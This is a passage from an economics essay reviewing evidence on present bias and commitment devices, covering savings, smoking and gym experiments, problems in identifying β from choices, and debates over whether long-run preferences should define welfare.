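The 411-peso increase was about 81% of what clients had in the bank at the start, but some of it may have come from the bank's visits to these clients to talk about saving. The bank made similar visits to another group without offering them the locked account. Clients who could lock their savings gained 288 pesos more on average than this group, a difference that could easily be chance. The locked account did better on a measure less sensitive to a few large savers. The proportion of clients whose balances grew by more than 20% was about 6 percentage points higher than in the visit-only group.

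Most of the accounts were little used. After a year, half still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only 6 of the 62 clients who had locked their money until it reached a certain amount had met that goal. By then, 110 of the accounts locked until a set date had matured, and the owners of 109 chose not to withdraw their savings. This is some evidence that they approved of the arrangement in hindsight, but it is weak because many of these accounts probably held about 2 dollars, too little to justify a trip to the bank.

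In the smoking trial, a person could pass the six-month test by abstaining for a few days, and the bank gave up to four weeks' notice. Giné and colleagues therefore put more weight on a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed that test, depending on how one counts people who couldn't be found or refused to take it. The pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among smokers offered the contract.

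Those are large effects for a contract that only 11% signed. If the offer made no difference to smokers who turned it down, the 3-point rise came entirely from the signers, and about 27 in every 100 of them quit because of the contract. Since 34 in 100 signers passed at six months, roughly four in five of those who passed would otherwise have kept smoking. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the contract didn't simply attract smokers who were about to quit anyway.

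The penalty may not explain the whole effect, though. Bank employees visited most signers every week to collect deposits, and someone expecting a visit may not want to admit to smoking. According to *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary of the trial by the poverty research centre J-PAL, nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits and how much from the money. Two of the researchers also had ties to stickK, a website that offers commitment contracts. Dean Karlan was its president, and Jonathan Zinman was on its research advisory board.

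Schilbach's study of cyclists showed most clearly that some people will pay to constrain themselves. In the version Laibson describes, a cyclist could choose either 150 rupees whether or not he was sober, or a payment of 120 rupees if he was sober and 60 if he wasn't. The second option gave him 30 rupees less if he was sober and 90 less if he wasn't. He could have taken the 150 and stayed sober anyway, so he had little reason to accept less unless he wanted to make drinking more expensive.

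The workers in Kaur and colleagues' study nearly always reached their targets. John attributes this to the contract, in which the employer set a large penalty, half a day's earnings, and the workers set their own targets, which were cautious. A worker therefore couldn't choose a penalty too small to matter, though she could choose too easy a goal. In John's savings experiment, people chose the penalty themselves.

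### When the penalty is too small

Suppose the runner's β is 0.7, but he believes it is 0.72. He expects the run to be worth −6 + 0.72 × 8 = −0.24 to him in the morning, so he thinks any penalty above 0.24 will get him out of bed. To be safe, he signs a contract with a penalty of 0.3. In the morning, however, the run is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 to him, so he prefers to stay in bed and pay the penalty, which leaves him 0.3 worse off than if he had never signed the contract.

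If he had known that his β was 0.7, he would have chosen a penalty above 0.4 and gone running. If he had believed it was 0.75 or more, he would have seen no need for a contract. Only someone whose belief falls between those values signs up and loses money. In John's model, even a slightly naive person chooses a penalty slightly too small to work at all, so the harm doesn't shrink steadily to zero as people get to know themselves better.

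He could avoid this by choosing a penalty of 5, but he might fall ill and have to pay it. In John's model, this risk leads people to choose the smallest penalty they think will work. Some people are also right to refuse because of it. A man with a β of 0.2 needs a penalty above 4.4 to make him run. If illness or work will stop him one morning in three, he will pay at least 1.47 a morning on average and gain only 1.33 from running (two-thirds of 8 − 6). If he knows all this, he won't sign. If he wrongly believes his β is 0.7, he expects a penalty of just over 0.4 to be enough and signs a contract that will fail. Among people who know they can't manage without help, the more naive ones are therefore more likely to sign.

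John tested these ideas with a bank in another part of the same Philippine region. She surveyed 913 people in low-income areas, 94% of them women, who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. The bank helped people make a savings plan and gave them an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. It then offered half of them, chosen at random, an account that committed them to regular instalments. The client set a fee when she signed, and if she fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account and gave the fee to charity. The fee had to be at least 150 pesos, or 250 for a larger savings goal. The bank offered a quarter of the sample an account with locked withdrawals, as in the earlier experiment, and offered the rest nothing more.

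Of the 423 people who received the bank's instalment offer, 114 (27%) accepted. By the date each person had set for her goal, about four months later, people who had received the offer had saved on average 429 pesos (10 dollars) more than the control group. The control group had saved 27 pesos on average, despite having a plan and a free account. The locked account raised savings by only 148 pesos, although 42% accepted it. Clients who accepted the instalment offer had to keep making deposits to avoid a fee, whereas most of those with a locked account never added to it.

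But 63 of the 114 clients (55%) defaulted and lost fees of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. Of these, 31 lost everything they had paid in. Most clients either completed every instalment (51) or never made a deposit after the opening one (35).

Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well. If emergencies had forced people to give up, defaults would have been spread over the months. But 31% of clients stopped after the first instalment, while people in the final survey reported emergencies at a rate of about 3% a week. The fees clients chose also suggest a mistake, because 80% picked the smallest one allowed. People who were unsure of their willpower but right about it on average would have chosen larger fees to be safe.

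John also tried to measure self-knowledge directly. She asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant meals to use over two years, and say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among people whose choices about money were present-biased, those who reported more temptation were less likely to accept the instalment account, and chose higher fees if they did. They were also less likely to sign up and then default. These results fit the theory, but only about 17% of the sample gave present-biased answers, so the comparisons depend on a few dozen people. Only 22% of the defaulters gave present-biased answers. Choices about money are a poor measure of present bias, which may be why the test missed so many of them, but John's measures of time preferences leave most of the defaults unexplained.

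Family circumstances probably explain some of the remaining defaults. Clients who had little say in household spending defaulted more often, perhaps because they learned after signing that their relatives objected to setting the money aside every week. Overestimating relatives' support could lead to default just as overestimating one's own self-control could.

A larger minimum penalty could help or harm. The runner who would choose a penalty of 0.3 is better off if the minimum is 0.5, because he then either gets out of bed or doesn't sign. If the minimum is 0.35, he still stays in bed and pays more.

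Losses like these may be common. In John's comparison, only 20% of people who placed commercial bets on their own weight loss won, and the others lost 143 dollars on average. Only 34% of patients with high blood pressure who paid in advance for check-ups attended any. Still, people who fail may have gained something by trying. Several of the smokers who lost their deposits said they had spent less on cigarettes. People who failed the test had also generally put less money at risk than those who passed.

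### Why so few people buy commitment

If many people have present bias and know it, firms should be able to make money by selling commitment. Laibson observes in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015) that firms hardly ever do. Even in experiments, usually only a minority bind themselves, and few will pay much to do so. Very few commitment products have reached the market without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students, who founded stickK, for example.

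He argues that people who fully understand their present bias can have good reasons to refuse to commit. In his model, someone has to do a task that takes about an hour, such as joining a workplace pension scheme, and loses 5 dollars in employer contributions for every day she delays. Some days are busier than others, so the hour costs her between 0 and 40 dollars, 20 on average. Her β is 0.7. She can stay free to choose the day, or commit in advance to doing the task tomorrow.

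If she commits, the task costs her 20 dollars on average, because she has to do it however busy she is. If she stays free, she puts it off until a day when it costs less than about 14.70 dollars, and Laibson's formulas imply an average total of about 16 dollars in effort and lost contributions. A perfectly patient person would do the task on any day when it cost less than 20 dollars, and would lose about 15 in total. Present bias therefore costs her only about 1 dollar. Committing would cost her 4 dollars more than procrastinating, so she would refuse the contract even if it were free.

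Commitment makes sense if her days are more alike, because she gains less by waiting for a quiet one. If the hour always costs between 15 and 25 dollars, the same formulas put the average cost of staying free at about 23 dollars, compared with 20 for committing. She would accept a contract that cost nothing, but not one that cost 5 dollars, Laibson's rough estimate of the price and trouble of arranging one. If she believed her β was 0.85, she would expect staying free to cost less than 21 dollars, so she would pay almost nothing to commit. Laibson doubts that many people are completely naive, so he thinks naivety is only part of the explanation, along with the uncertainty and the price.

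This explanation works best for a task that someone needs to do once. A smoker faces the same temptation several times a day, so he could lose far more than a dollar by not committing, and Laibson leaves open how many realistic situations would make commitment valuable. His calculations explain why demand drops when people have to pay even a little. At Berkeley, most subjects chose commitment when it was free, but hardly any would pay 25 cents for it. Laibson mentions Schilbach's cyclists as an exception, since about a third still chose the sobriety payment when it cost them money.

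People also seem to like strict devices when strictness is free. In an experiment by John Beshears, Laibson and others, participants divided $100 between an ordinary account and one with a penalty for early withdrawal, both paying 22% interest. They put 35% of their money in the restricted account when the penalty was 10%, 43% when it was 20%, and 56% when they couldn't withdraw early. Someone who cared only about flexibility would have put less in the strictest account. Because both accounts paid the same rate, participants gave up no interest for the restriction, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have paid for it.

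Laibson later pointed out that institutions bind people all the time without advertising it. Universities set weekly problem sets that count towards the final mark, employers make people clock in, and most mortgages require a full payment every month. Students and workers mostly don't ask for this. If they were sophisticated about their self-control problems, firms would advertise their strictness, and if they were naive about them, they would prefer an employer who left them alone.

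Laibson's solution is that people may choose an employer by asking which workers are happiest in hindsight, without predicting their own behaviour. Strict firms can then attract naive workers if the strictness leaves people better off, because applicants see only that the staff are satisfied. This works poorly when the consequences take decades to appear, as with pensions and health, or when nobody publishes how earlier customers fared. His own example is a 3,000-dollar treadmill that he used fewer than ten times before giving it away.

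### If signing up were a clean signal

Some economists doubt that everyone who signs one of these contracts endorses the goal and fears falling short of it, since people also sign up for other reasons. If everyone did, the experiments would show that a substantial minority of people have long-run preferences that they will risk money for. A cyclist who gives up 30 rupees a day to make drinking expensive provides much stronger evidence than a smoker who tells a pollster that he wants to quit. That would still be true if the cyclist later failed the alcohol test, because he was afraid of failing.

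Refusals would still be hard to interpret. Some of the 89% of Philippine smokers who turned down the contract were probably naive, and others may have known that losing a small deposit wouldn't stop them from smoking. Take-up would therefore give a minimum for the number of people who endorse a goal, possibly far below the true number.

The terms people choose would be less reliable evidence of what they endorse than the goals they set. Most clients in John's study chose the smallest possible fee, but they may have misjudged how much pressure they needed. If so, a bank that took the small fee as a wish for gentle enforcement would be helping them to fail.

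A decision made after trying the device is better evidence than the first one. At the end of her study, John invited clients to order the instalment account again, which took a good deal of paperwork but no money. About 45% did, or 12% of everyone the bank had originally reached with the offer. The share who approved of the account was probably higher, because some who had reached their goal may have had nothing more to save for. Two-thirds of the clients who had completed their plans ordered it again, and so did 29% of those who had defaulted. The defaulters who came back may have wanted to save badly enough that losing a day's wage didn't put them off, or they may have been as overconfident as they were the first time.

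## Reversals and commitments without a self-control problem

A person with perfect self-control can also drop a plan or sign a commitment contract. He may drop the plan because he learned something after making it, or because he did not know in advance what he would want. He may sign the contract because he misjudges what it is worth to him.

An observer rarely knows what a person has learned since making a plan. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) illustrate this in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* with the Amsterdam snack experiment. Averaged over all conditions, about half of the office workers chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth did when the snacks arrived.

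Suppose none of the workers has any present bias. On four days out of five, each would enjoy crisps 1 unit more than an apple. On the remaining one in five, having eaten too much, each would enjoy the apple 5 units more. A week ahead, 62% already know which kind of day it will be and 38% don't. Those who don't know choose the apple in advance, because its expected advantage (0.2 × 5) is larger than that of the crisps (0.8 × 1). About 50% of the workers therefore choose the apple in advance (the 38%, plus a fifth of the 62%), and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% switch from the apple to crisps, and nobody switches the other way.

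*Time Preferences*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, argues that changes of taste should go in both directions about equally often. Its example is thirsty people choosing juice, of whom 60% preferred some juice now to twice as much in five minutes, but only 30% preferred the smaller amount when both were delayed by 20 minutes. But in the apple example, the switches all go one way because, when the worker plans, a rare but strong preference for the apple outweighs a common but weak preference for crisps.

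If the hungry workers who had asked for fruit were all alike and merely uncertain about what they would want later, the 18% who still wanted it must have cared, on average, at least 4.6 times as much (82/18) about getting it as the 82% who switched cared about getting something else. That seems unlikely for a free snack, but we can't rule it out from the number of people who switched.

### What revised choices can prove

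Strack and Taubinsky prove a general result about experiments in which people make the same choice twice. They assume an observer knows how a person ranks the options in advance and exactly how often she will hold each possible ranking later, which is more than any real experiment reveals. They call her time-consistent if she correctly predicts the odds of the circumstances she might face and ranks the options in advance by how much she would enjoy each one on average.

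Suppose the options lie along a line, like the number of tasks to do today, and when the day comes she has one favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. If the observer knows her complete advance ranking, her choices rule out time consistency only if she prefers some option A to another option B in advance, but later prefers B to A in every possible circumstance. If the observer knows only part of her advance ranking, a longer cycle of contradictions can also rule out time consistency. The condition about the line always holds when there are only two options, as with the apple and the crisps.

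An observer can conclude that someone who plans to do half of her work today is time-inconsistent only if she does less than half every single time. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment that found this pattern. Assuming that extra work becomes steadily more unpleasant makes the test barely any stricter. With three or more options that don't fall on a single scale, such as different meals, an observer can sometimes detect inconsistency in other ways, but not much more easily.

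Estimates of β have the same weakness. Strack and Taubinsky describe a person who plans to split her work equally between two dates but does an average of 45% of it on the first, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These figures roughly match the Berkeley experiment with Greek letters and Tetris. The table shows the β that fits them, depending on how the unpleasantness of work varies and on whether total unpleasantness rises with the square or the cube of the amount of work.

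| How unpleasant work is on the two dates | β (square) | β (cube) |
|---|---|---|
| Varies independently on each date (the usual assumption) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| A bad first date makes the second about as bad | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| A bad first date makes the second even worse | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| A bad first date makes the second somewhat bad | 0.56 | 0.15 |

A β above 1 would mean that she gives the present too little weight. Nobody would believe a β of 8.17, but every row fits the choices perfectly, so researchers can't use the choices to test the usual assumption, though they may have good reasons for it. Strack and Taubinsky use a looser model that lets the unpleasantness of work vary from day to day, and find that the Berkeley data fit any β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after they discard the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates.

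How much this matters depends on how much people's circumstances vary. A person whose revisions came only from a fixed β would revise her choices in much the same way each time. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger (2019) checked this in a field experiment on food deliveries, in which customers twice chose in advance and then chose again. Strack and Taubinsky report that the correlation between customers' tendencies to switch to unhealthier food in the two rounds was only 0.2 to 0.33.

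Strack and Taubinsky square these correlations and conclude that stable differences between people explain 4–11% of the variation. That may be too low. If each revision reflects a stable tendency plus unrelated noise, the correlation itself is the stable share, 20–33%. Either way, most of the variation comes from something that changed between the rounds, which might have been new information or a temptation that was stronger on some days than on others. If all the customers had the same present bias, it would shift their average choice without producing stable differences between them. The low correlations therefore show that people's choices fluctuate, not that the average β is 1.

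### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Many studies of present bias don't ask people to choose twice. They ask in a single session whether someone would take 100 dollars now or 110 in a week, and whether they would take 100 in four weeks or 110 in five. If the answers differ, researchers often infer that the person will change their mind when the four weeks are up. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that this inference runs together:

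- Stationarity: how a person ranks two payments today depends only on the amounts and the gap between the dates, not on how far away they are.
- Time invariance: a person feels the same about "now or in a week" whether you ask today or in a month.
- Time consistency: a person ranks the same two payments, on the same calendar dates, in the same way whenever you ask.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a woman's preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and today she would wait a week for the 110. By stationarity, she would also choose today to wait from week four to week five. By time invariance, she will still want to wait when week four arrives, so her choice is time-consistent. But if her preferences aren't time-invariant, we can't tell from her answers in one session whether she will change her mind.

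For example, a student who doubts that the experimenter will come back might take 100 dollars now rather than wait a week for more, but agree to wait from week four to week five, since both of those payments depend on his return. If he does come back in week four, she trusts him and still waits. Her preferences aren't stationary, but she is time-consistent. Another student might say in advance that he would wait in either case, then run out of cash in week four and take the 100. His original answers were stationary, but Halevy counts him as time-inconsistent because Halevy's definition considers only choices, whatever their cause. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a standard but stationarity has none.

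Halevy tested all three properties on first-year students at the University of British Columbia. He used their weekly tutorials, so collecting a payment took no extra effort. Students chose between 100 dollars now and amounts from 99 to 110 dollars a week later, and faced the same choices for weeks four and five. In week four they chose again between payment that day and payment the following week.

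Of the 117 students he analysed, 56 were time-consistent, or 70 if differences of a dollar don't count. Among the 61 who changed their minds by the stricter count, 25 had given stationary answers in the first session. Another 15 had given non-stationary answers but didn't change their minds. A researcher relying on the first session alone would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117.

In the β–δ model with a fixed β, students should be equally impatient about immediate payments in both sessions and more patient about distant ones. Only 3 of the 117 fitted this pattern exactly. Of those who changed their minds, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, a split that could easily arise by chance. About half of the 37 had chosen the immediate 100 dollars over every later amount in at least one session, and Halevy suspects that such students were short of cash.

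Halevy used money, which is a poor measure of present bias for the reasons given earlier, and small errors in people's choices could hide an exact pattern. His results are therefore stronger evidence against inferring from one session that people will later change their minds than against present bias itself.

### Leaving it to the last day

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that when someone acts isn't enough on its own to identify them as a procrastinator. Some economists have treated people who act just before a deadline as procrastinators because, in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a naive person puts off a report until the last possible Saturday.

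Heidhues and Strack consider a person who has to complete a task by a deadline or pay a penalty. Each day she learns how burdensome the task would be that day, and the burden is drawn independently from the same distribution every day. Like the person in Laibson's pension example, she may wait for a quieter day. As the deadline approaches, she has fewer chances of a quiet day, so waiting becomes less attractive. Heidhues and Strack show that, whatever her β, if she hasn't already done the task, the probability that she does it on a given day never falls as the deadline approaches.

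They then prove something close to the converse. For any β, any δ and any sequence of daily probabilities that never falls, some distribution of daily costs would lead a fully sophisticated or fully naive person to behave in exactly this way. An observer who knows only when people complete a task, and assumes nothing about their costs, therefore learns nothing about β.

Heidhues and Strack illustrate this with two people who each have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, and the other is sophisticated with a β of 0.8 and a slightly different distribution of daily costs. On each day, their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. If the fine is still unpaid on the last day, each has about a 73% chance of paying it.

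Researchers usually handle this problem by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs. In another example, the person is time-consistent, and an analyst knows her exact probabilities of finishing each day and the mean and variance of what the task is worth to her. If he wrongly assumes one of four standard shapes, he estimates her β at 0.56 to 0.82, depending on the shape. Some of the wrong models fit so well that he would have no reason to doubt them.

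The proof excludes tasks that bring a continuing benefit once they are done. It therefore doesn't apply to the gym members who took months to cancel, because each month of delay cost them another fee. In the cases it does cover, even a sophisticated person with present bias would always refuse an earlier deadline.

### When people find the sums difficult

Someone may also appear impatient because they find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by asking people to value both delayed payments and immediate payments that took the same kind of calculation to value. For example, a person might have to value 100 dollars that is reduced by 5% at each of several steps and paid today. Impatience can't affect how they value it, and there is a correct answer.

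The correct value is 95 dollars for one step and about 54 for twelve. A person who isn't sure might give answers closer to the middle, such as 85 and 60. He then seems to take 15% off for the first step and about 3% for each of the other eleven. If the steps were months, an economist would take this for hyperbolic discounting.

Enke and colleagues found that people's answers were hyperbolic in almost the same way with or without a real delay. The pattern was stronger among people who made inconsistent choices or were unsure of their answers, and when the problem was more complicated. An earlier version of the paper, *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), concludes that such mistakes would produce hyperbolic choices even in people who discounted exponentially.

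*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers a possible mechanism. In its model, people make larger errors when they have to weigh a big advantage on one dimension against a big disadvantage on another, such as more money against a longer wait. Asking someone how much money today would be as good as a later payment then makes them look more hyperbolic than they are. Asking how long a delay would make a payment as good as a given sum today has the opposite effect. A real preference should not depend on which question people are asked, so researchers can ask both and compare the answers. The paper attributes only some of the hyperbolic discounting found in these valuation tasks to complexity.

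Complexity is a less convincing explanation for a special preference for what happens now. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that discounting is often hyperbolic even when no payment is immediate, so confusion should affect distant choices as well. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2017), in *How Soon Is Now?*, estimated β for money at between 0.90 and 0.92, but found present bias only when subjects received same-day payments straight after the session. The sums are no harder when the money comes straight away than later in the day. The Berkeley subjects also used the same sliders in both weeks, so the task's difficulty can't easily explain why they put off more work in the second.

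But complexity matters for deciding what someone endorses. Enke and Graeber also found that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Many of their impatient choices were probably guesses they were happy to correct.

### Contracts to go to the gym, and to stay away

A person who changes a plan because of new information wants to stay free to do so, while a person who fears a lapse wants to be bound to the plan. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes using this difference to distinguish temptation from uncertainty, by testing whether people prefer commitment or flexibility. The test works only if people who choose commitment do so because they fear a lapse.

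Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, checked this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They had found thirty-three earlier studies of how many people take up commitment contracts, all but two of them from the previous ten years. Their own experiment began with an online survey, after which they recorded the members' visits for four weeks. (The figures below are from the October 2020 version, and the published article of 2022 reaches the same conclusions.)

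Each member chose between an unconditional 80 dollars and 80 dollars paid only if they visited the gym at least 8 times in the four weeks, then made the same choice for targets of 12 and 16 visits. The conditional payment could never leave them with more money, so the obvious reason to choose it was to make themselves go. It was chosen by 64% of members for the 8-visit target, 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. Carrera and colleagues also gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random, and it raised their attendance by 3.51 visits. These results resemble those of the savings and smoking experiments.

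But the members also chose between 80 dollars with no conditions and 80 dollars only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27–34% chose the conditional payment. About half of the people who signed a contract to go more also signed one to go less. Few people can have a self-control problem in both directions. Carrera and colleagues ruled out that members had confused the two kinds of contract or stopped paying attention. Members who expected to go far more often than a target were almost as likely to sign as those who expected to fall short of it.

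Carrera and colleagues attribute much of this to people misjudging what the contracts are worth to them. Pressure to accept an offer could have a similar effect. Of all members, 49% signed a contract to make at least 12 visits. If half of them would also have signed a contract to make fewer than 12, only about a quarter of members gave clear evidence of wanting to be made to go more.

### Do the people who sign have more to fear?

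To find out who was signing the contracts, Carrera and colleagues measured self-control without them. They asked members how often they expected to go at different rewards per visit, and how much they would pay for a higher reward. Suppose a woman expects to go 8 times. Raising her reward by 1 dollar a visit will bring her about 8 dollars, and the raise should be worth only that much to her if she expects to go as often as she wants to. If she would pay 10 dollars for it, she must also value the incentive to go more often. On average, members valued each additional future visit at between 1.78 and 3 dollars, which suggests that they knew something about their present bias.

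This measure was unrelated to whether a member signed a contract to go more. Estimates of each member's β and believed β, which averaged 0.55 and 0.84, were also unrelated to signing. Carrera and colleagues also told some randomly chosen members how often they had gone in the past and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits. Their average believed β fell from 0.86 to 0.78, so they became more aware of their present bias, but they were less likely to sign contracts to go more.

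This fits John's model, in which more naive people can be more likely to sign. Carrera and colleagues likewise found that, when the β–δ model allows for uncertainty and misjudgement, greater self-knowledge should reduce demand for contracts with penalties. Signing may therefore indicate that someone underestimates their self-control problem.

Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the 8-, 12- or 16-visit contract were worse off by the equivalent of 7.91, 18.69 or 10.51 dollars on average. Many missed the target and lost the 80 dollars. Others put off going at the start and then went too often at the end to avoid losing the money. Society as a whole gained modestly, since the lost payments could benefit other people. Paying everyone a fixed amount per visit, set to raise attendance by the same amount, did far better, and the estimated best subsidy was 7.54 dollars a visit. These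 calculations assume that the long-run preference is the right standard for welfare.

According to FORRT's *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an entry in an online record of replications, a 2024 reproduction confirmed all of the main results, although the entry also lists the outcome as "mixed". The reproduction concerned the original study, so it doesn't show whether members of another gym would behave the same way. Carrera and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other behaviours or contracts.

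Other studies, including the Berkeley experiment, find that people who commit have more present bias. Strack and Taubinsky accept the Berkeley result as evidence of some stable differences between people. Halevy notes that in the Philippine savings experiment, people who gave present-biased answers to hypothetical questions were more likely to open a locked account. But Zhang and Greiner found no relation between present bias and commitment in Sydney.

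Differences between the contracts may explain some of the disagreement. The Berkeley device was free and carried no penalty, and subjects had already seen themselves put off work once. A gym member who signed risked 80 dollars on how four weeks would go, which she could only guess, so misjudgement and bad luck matter much more in her case.

### Designs that separate signal from noise

The simplest check is to offer people contracts in both directions, because those who sign both are probably not doing so out of fear that they will lapse. This is easy to add to a study, but it can't show whether someone who signs only one contract understands its terms.

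Another advantage of Carrera and colleagues' question about rewards is that the amount someone would pay for a higher reward can be any number, so one person's answer may be badly off, but errors in both directions cancel out in the average. People can only accept or refuse a contract, and uncertainty and misjudgement can push the share who accept above or below the share with a self-control problem.

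When people can revise their choices, Strack and Taubinsky recommend asking how strongly they prefer each option as well as which one they choose. Suppose that a week ahead, a worker would give up 1 dollar, out of money she will receive much later, to get an apple instead of crisps. On the day, she would give up 1 dollar to get the crisps on four occasions out of five, and 5 dollars to get the apple on the fifth. The apple is worth an average of 20 cents to her on the day (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1), less than the dollar she would have given up in advance. For a time-consistent person, the average value on the day would equal the value in advance, so her choices rule out time consistency even though she doesn't always switch.

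This works only if money much later is worth the same to her whether she is hungry or full. Strack and Taubinsky think similar assumptions are plausible for Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, which paid people later for work they did now. The β from that study is therefore better supported than estimates based on how people divide tasks between two nearby weeks. Strack and Taubinsky add that researchers could do without money if the second batch of work were a year away, because people would learn almost nothing about it between planning the work and starting the first batch.

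Heidhues and Strack suggest a similar remedy for deadlines. They would ask people each day what they would pay to keep waiting or to be relieved of the task. In one of their examples, five days of answers barely narrow the possible values of β, while twenty days narrow them to a small range if the analyst already knows δ.

A worker who fails the test with the apple may not have present bias. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of time consistency requires correct predictions, so a worker who underestimated her appetite would fail it too. To distinguish this mistake from present bias, a researcher would also have to vary how hungry people are when they plan, as Read and van Leeuwen did in Amsterdam.

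## Should the patient self decide for the present self?

Suppose a researcher has ruled out new information, changing tastes and wrong predictions, and has established that the man who plans a run every evening and stays in bed every morning has a β of 0.7. That still doesn't settle whether fining him for staying in bed would benefit him.

Many economists answer with the long-run criterion, which measures welfare by the person's own utility and δ but sets β to 1. His run takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 of benefit, so by this standard it is worth 2, and a fine that gets him out of bed helps him. Bryan and colleagues note that signing a commitment contract always improves welfare by the same standard, but that holds only for people who foresee their own behaviour. Many of the clients who lost their fees in John's savings experiment did not foresee theirs.

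There are two reasons to let the evening plan prevail. One is that he made it earlier, just as a promise binds someone because they have already given it. The other is that he made it under better conditions, with no immediate discomfort to sway him. Earlier decisions are often made under better conditions, but not always. A man who gives away his savings during a manic episode decides to do so before he decides to ask for the money back, and hardly anyone would say that coming first gives that decision more authority.

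### The case for setting β to 1

One argument for the criterion is that no moment is special. The man plans on Monday evening to run on Tuesday, and he starts to discount Wednesday's benefit on Tuesday morning only because Tuesday has become the present.

A vote in which Tuesday morning loses to all the other dates would be an unreliable way to settle this. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a working paper published as an article in 2009, explain that counting dates favours the long-run view, but counting how often people face each kind of decision might favour the short-run view. The condition in which people judge best may also be an unusual one. Bernheim and Rangel add that people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate. So the argument supports neutrality between moments, and the evening matters only because the man is closer to neutral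 then.

Another argument is that people side with their long-run preferences when asked, as most American smokers do. But their answer may depend on when they are asked. The economist Robert Sugden also doubts that many people acknowledge having self-control problems. Lever, in a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, objects that Sugden relies on the low take-up of commitment devices and defines self-control problems too narrowly. Lever would count any failure to follow through on one's stable medium- and long-term goals. The objection about take-up is a good one, since people may turn down such devices whether they are naive or sophisticated about their self-control problems.

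Finally, the criterion treats the extra weight on the present as an error. Critics reply that even if inconsistency is a fault, it doesn't show which of the two rankings to correct. One could equally treat the morning ranking as the man's real one and change his plans to match. Economists assumed consistent preferences largely because they made models easier to work with, and that doesn't give people a reason to have such preferences.

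Changing his plans to match what he does would have odd results, however. With the same costs and benefits, the man would have to discount the future by at least 25% a day to stay in bed and still rank the run the same way however far off it was. Anything a month away would then count for less than a five-thousandth of its value, and he presumably wouldn't want to plan his rent or his holidays that way. If he wants one ranking for all his decisions, the long-run one is much easier to live with. But he may be content to be inconsistent about running.

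None of this implies that rationality requires patience. The economist Bryan Caplan does argue that future utility should count as much as present utility, so that any discounting is irrational. Rizzo and Whitman replied to him in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, a debate about their book. The long-run criterion is more modest than Caplan's position because it leaves δ alone. Suppose a woman values each year's enjoyment at half the previous year's, spends her money early as planned and is poor in old age. The criterion gives no reason to interfere with her, since it removes only the extra weight people give to whatever moment is present.

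### Who bears the cost of the plan

On Monday evening the man assigns 6 units of effort to Tuesday morning. *Which side are you on* (Read, 2006) is about the ethics of self-command, and the question in its title is hard to answer here because siding with the evening plan means siding with the man when he feels none of that effort.

But when he stays in bed on Tuesday, he also causes a loss that he won't feel until Wednesday, when he misses out on 8 units of benefit. On Monday evening he is neither making the effort nor receiving the benefit, and we normally want a judge to have no such stake in the decision. However, like Rachel before her ten-mile run, he may have forgotten how the effort feels.

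This is a good objection to obeying the plan, but it doesn't refute the long-run criterion, which counts effort and enjoyment as the person actually experiences them. The woman who locked up her snacks after lunch because of projection bias made a mistake by that criterion. Economists who equate "what she planned" with "what is best with β set to 1" assume that she predicted her tastes correctly.

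The earlier choice can also be the indulgent one. Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, studied people who have trouble choosing luxuries, such as a cruise, over necessities, such as saving for a child's education. They argue that these people may commit themselves in advance to indulging. An adviser who always backed the earlier choice would then recommend the cruise, even though saving is the more patient option.

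Sometimes we can avoid taking sides. Rasmusen (2012) models one person as three successive selves who can't borrow against future income. He shows that suppressing a vice can leave all of them better off if the future self also transfers something to the present self. Suppose a friend gives the runner a treat worth 2 on Tuesday morning, on condition that he runs, and takes back something worth 2 on Wednesday. On Tuesday the deal is worth −6 + 2 + 0.7 × (8 − 2) = 0.2, so he prefers it to staying in bed. He is also better off on Wednesday, and he would have accepted the deal on Monday evening.

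The friend has to tie the treat to the run. Otherwise the man would take the treat and stay in bed, since on its own it is worth 2 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.6 to him on Tuesday. The ban on borrowing also matters, because if he could borrow, he would already have brought some of Wednesday's enjoyment forward.

As a general standard, requiring every self to gain rules out too few plans. Bernheim and Rangel point out that economists who apply this standard usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. A plan to save everything for the last day of life then counts as optimal, even for someone with no present bias, because any change would make the last self worse off.

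### Is there a rational person inside?

Setting β to 1 is an example of preference purification, a term that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). An economist who purifies preferences treats choices that break the rules of rational choice as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and counts satisfying those reconstructed preferences as welfare.

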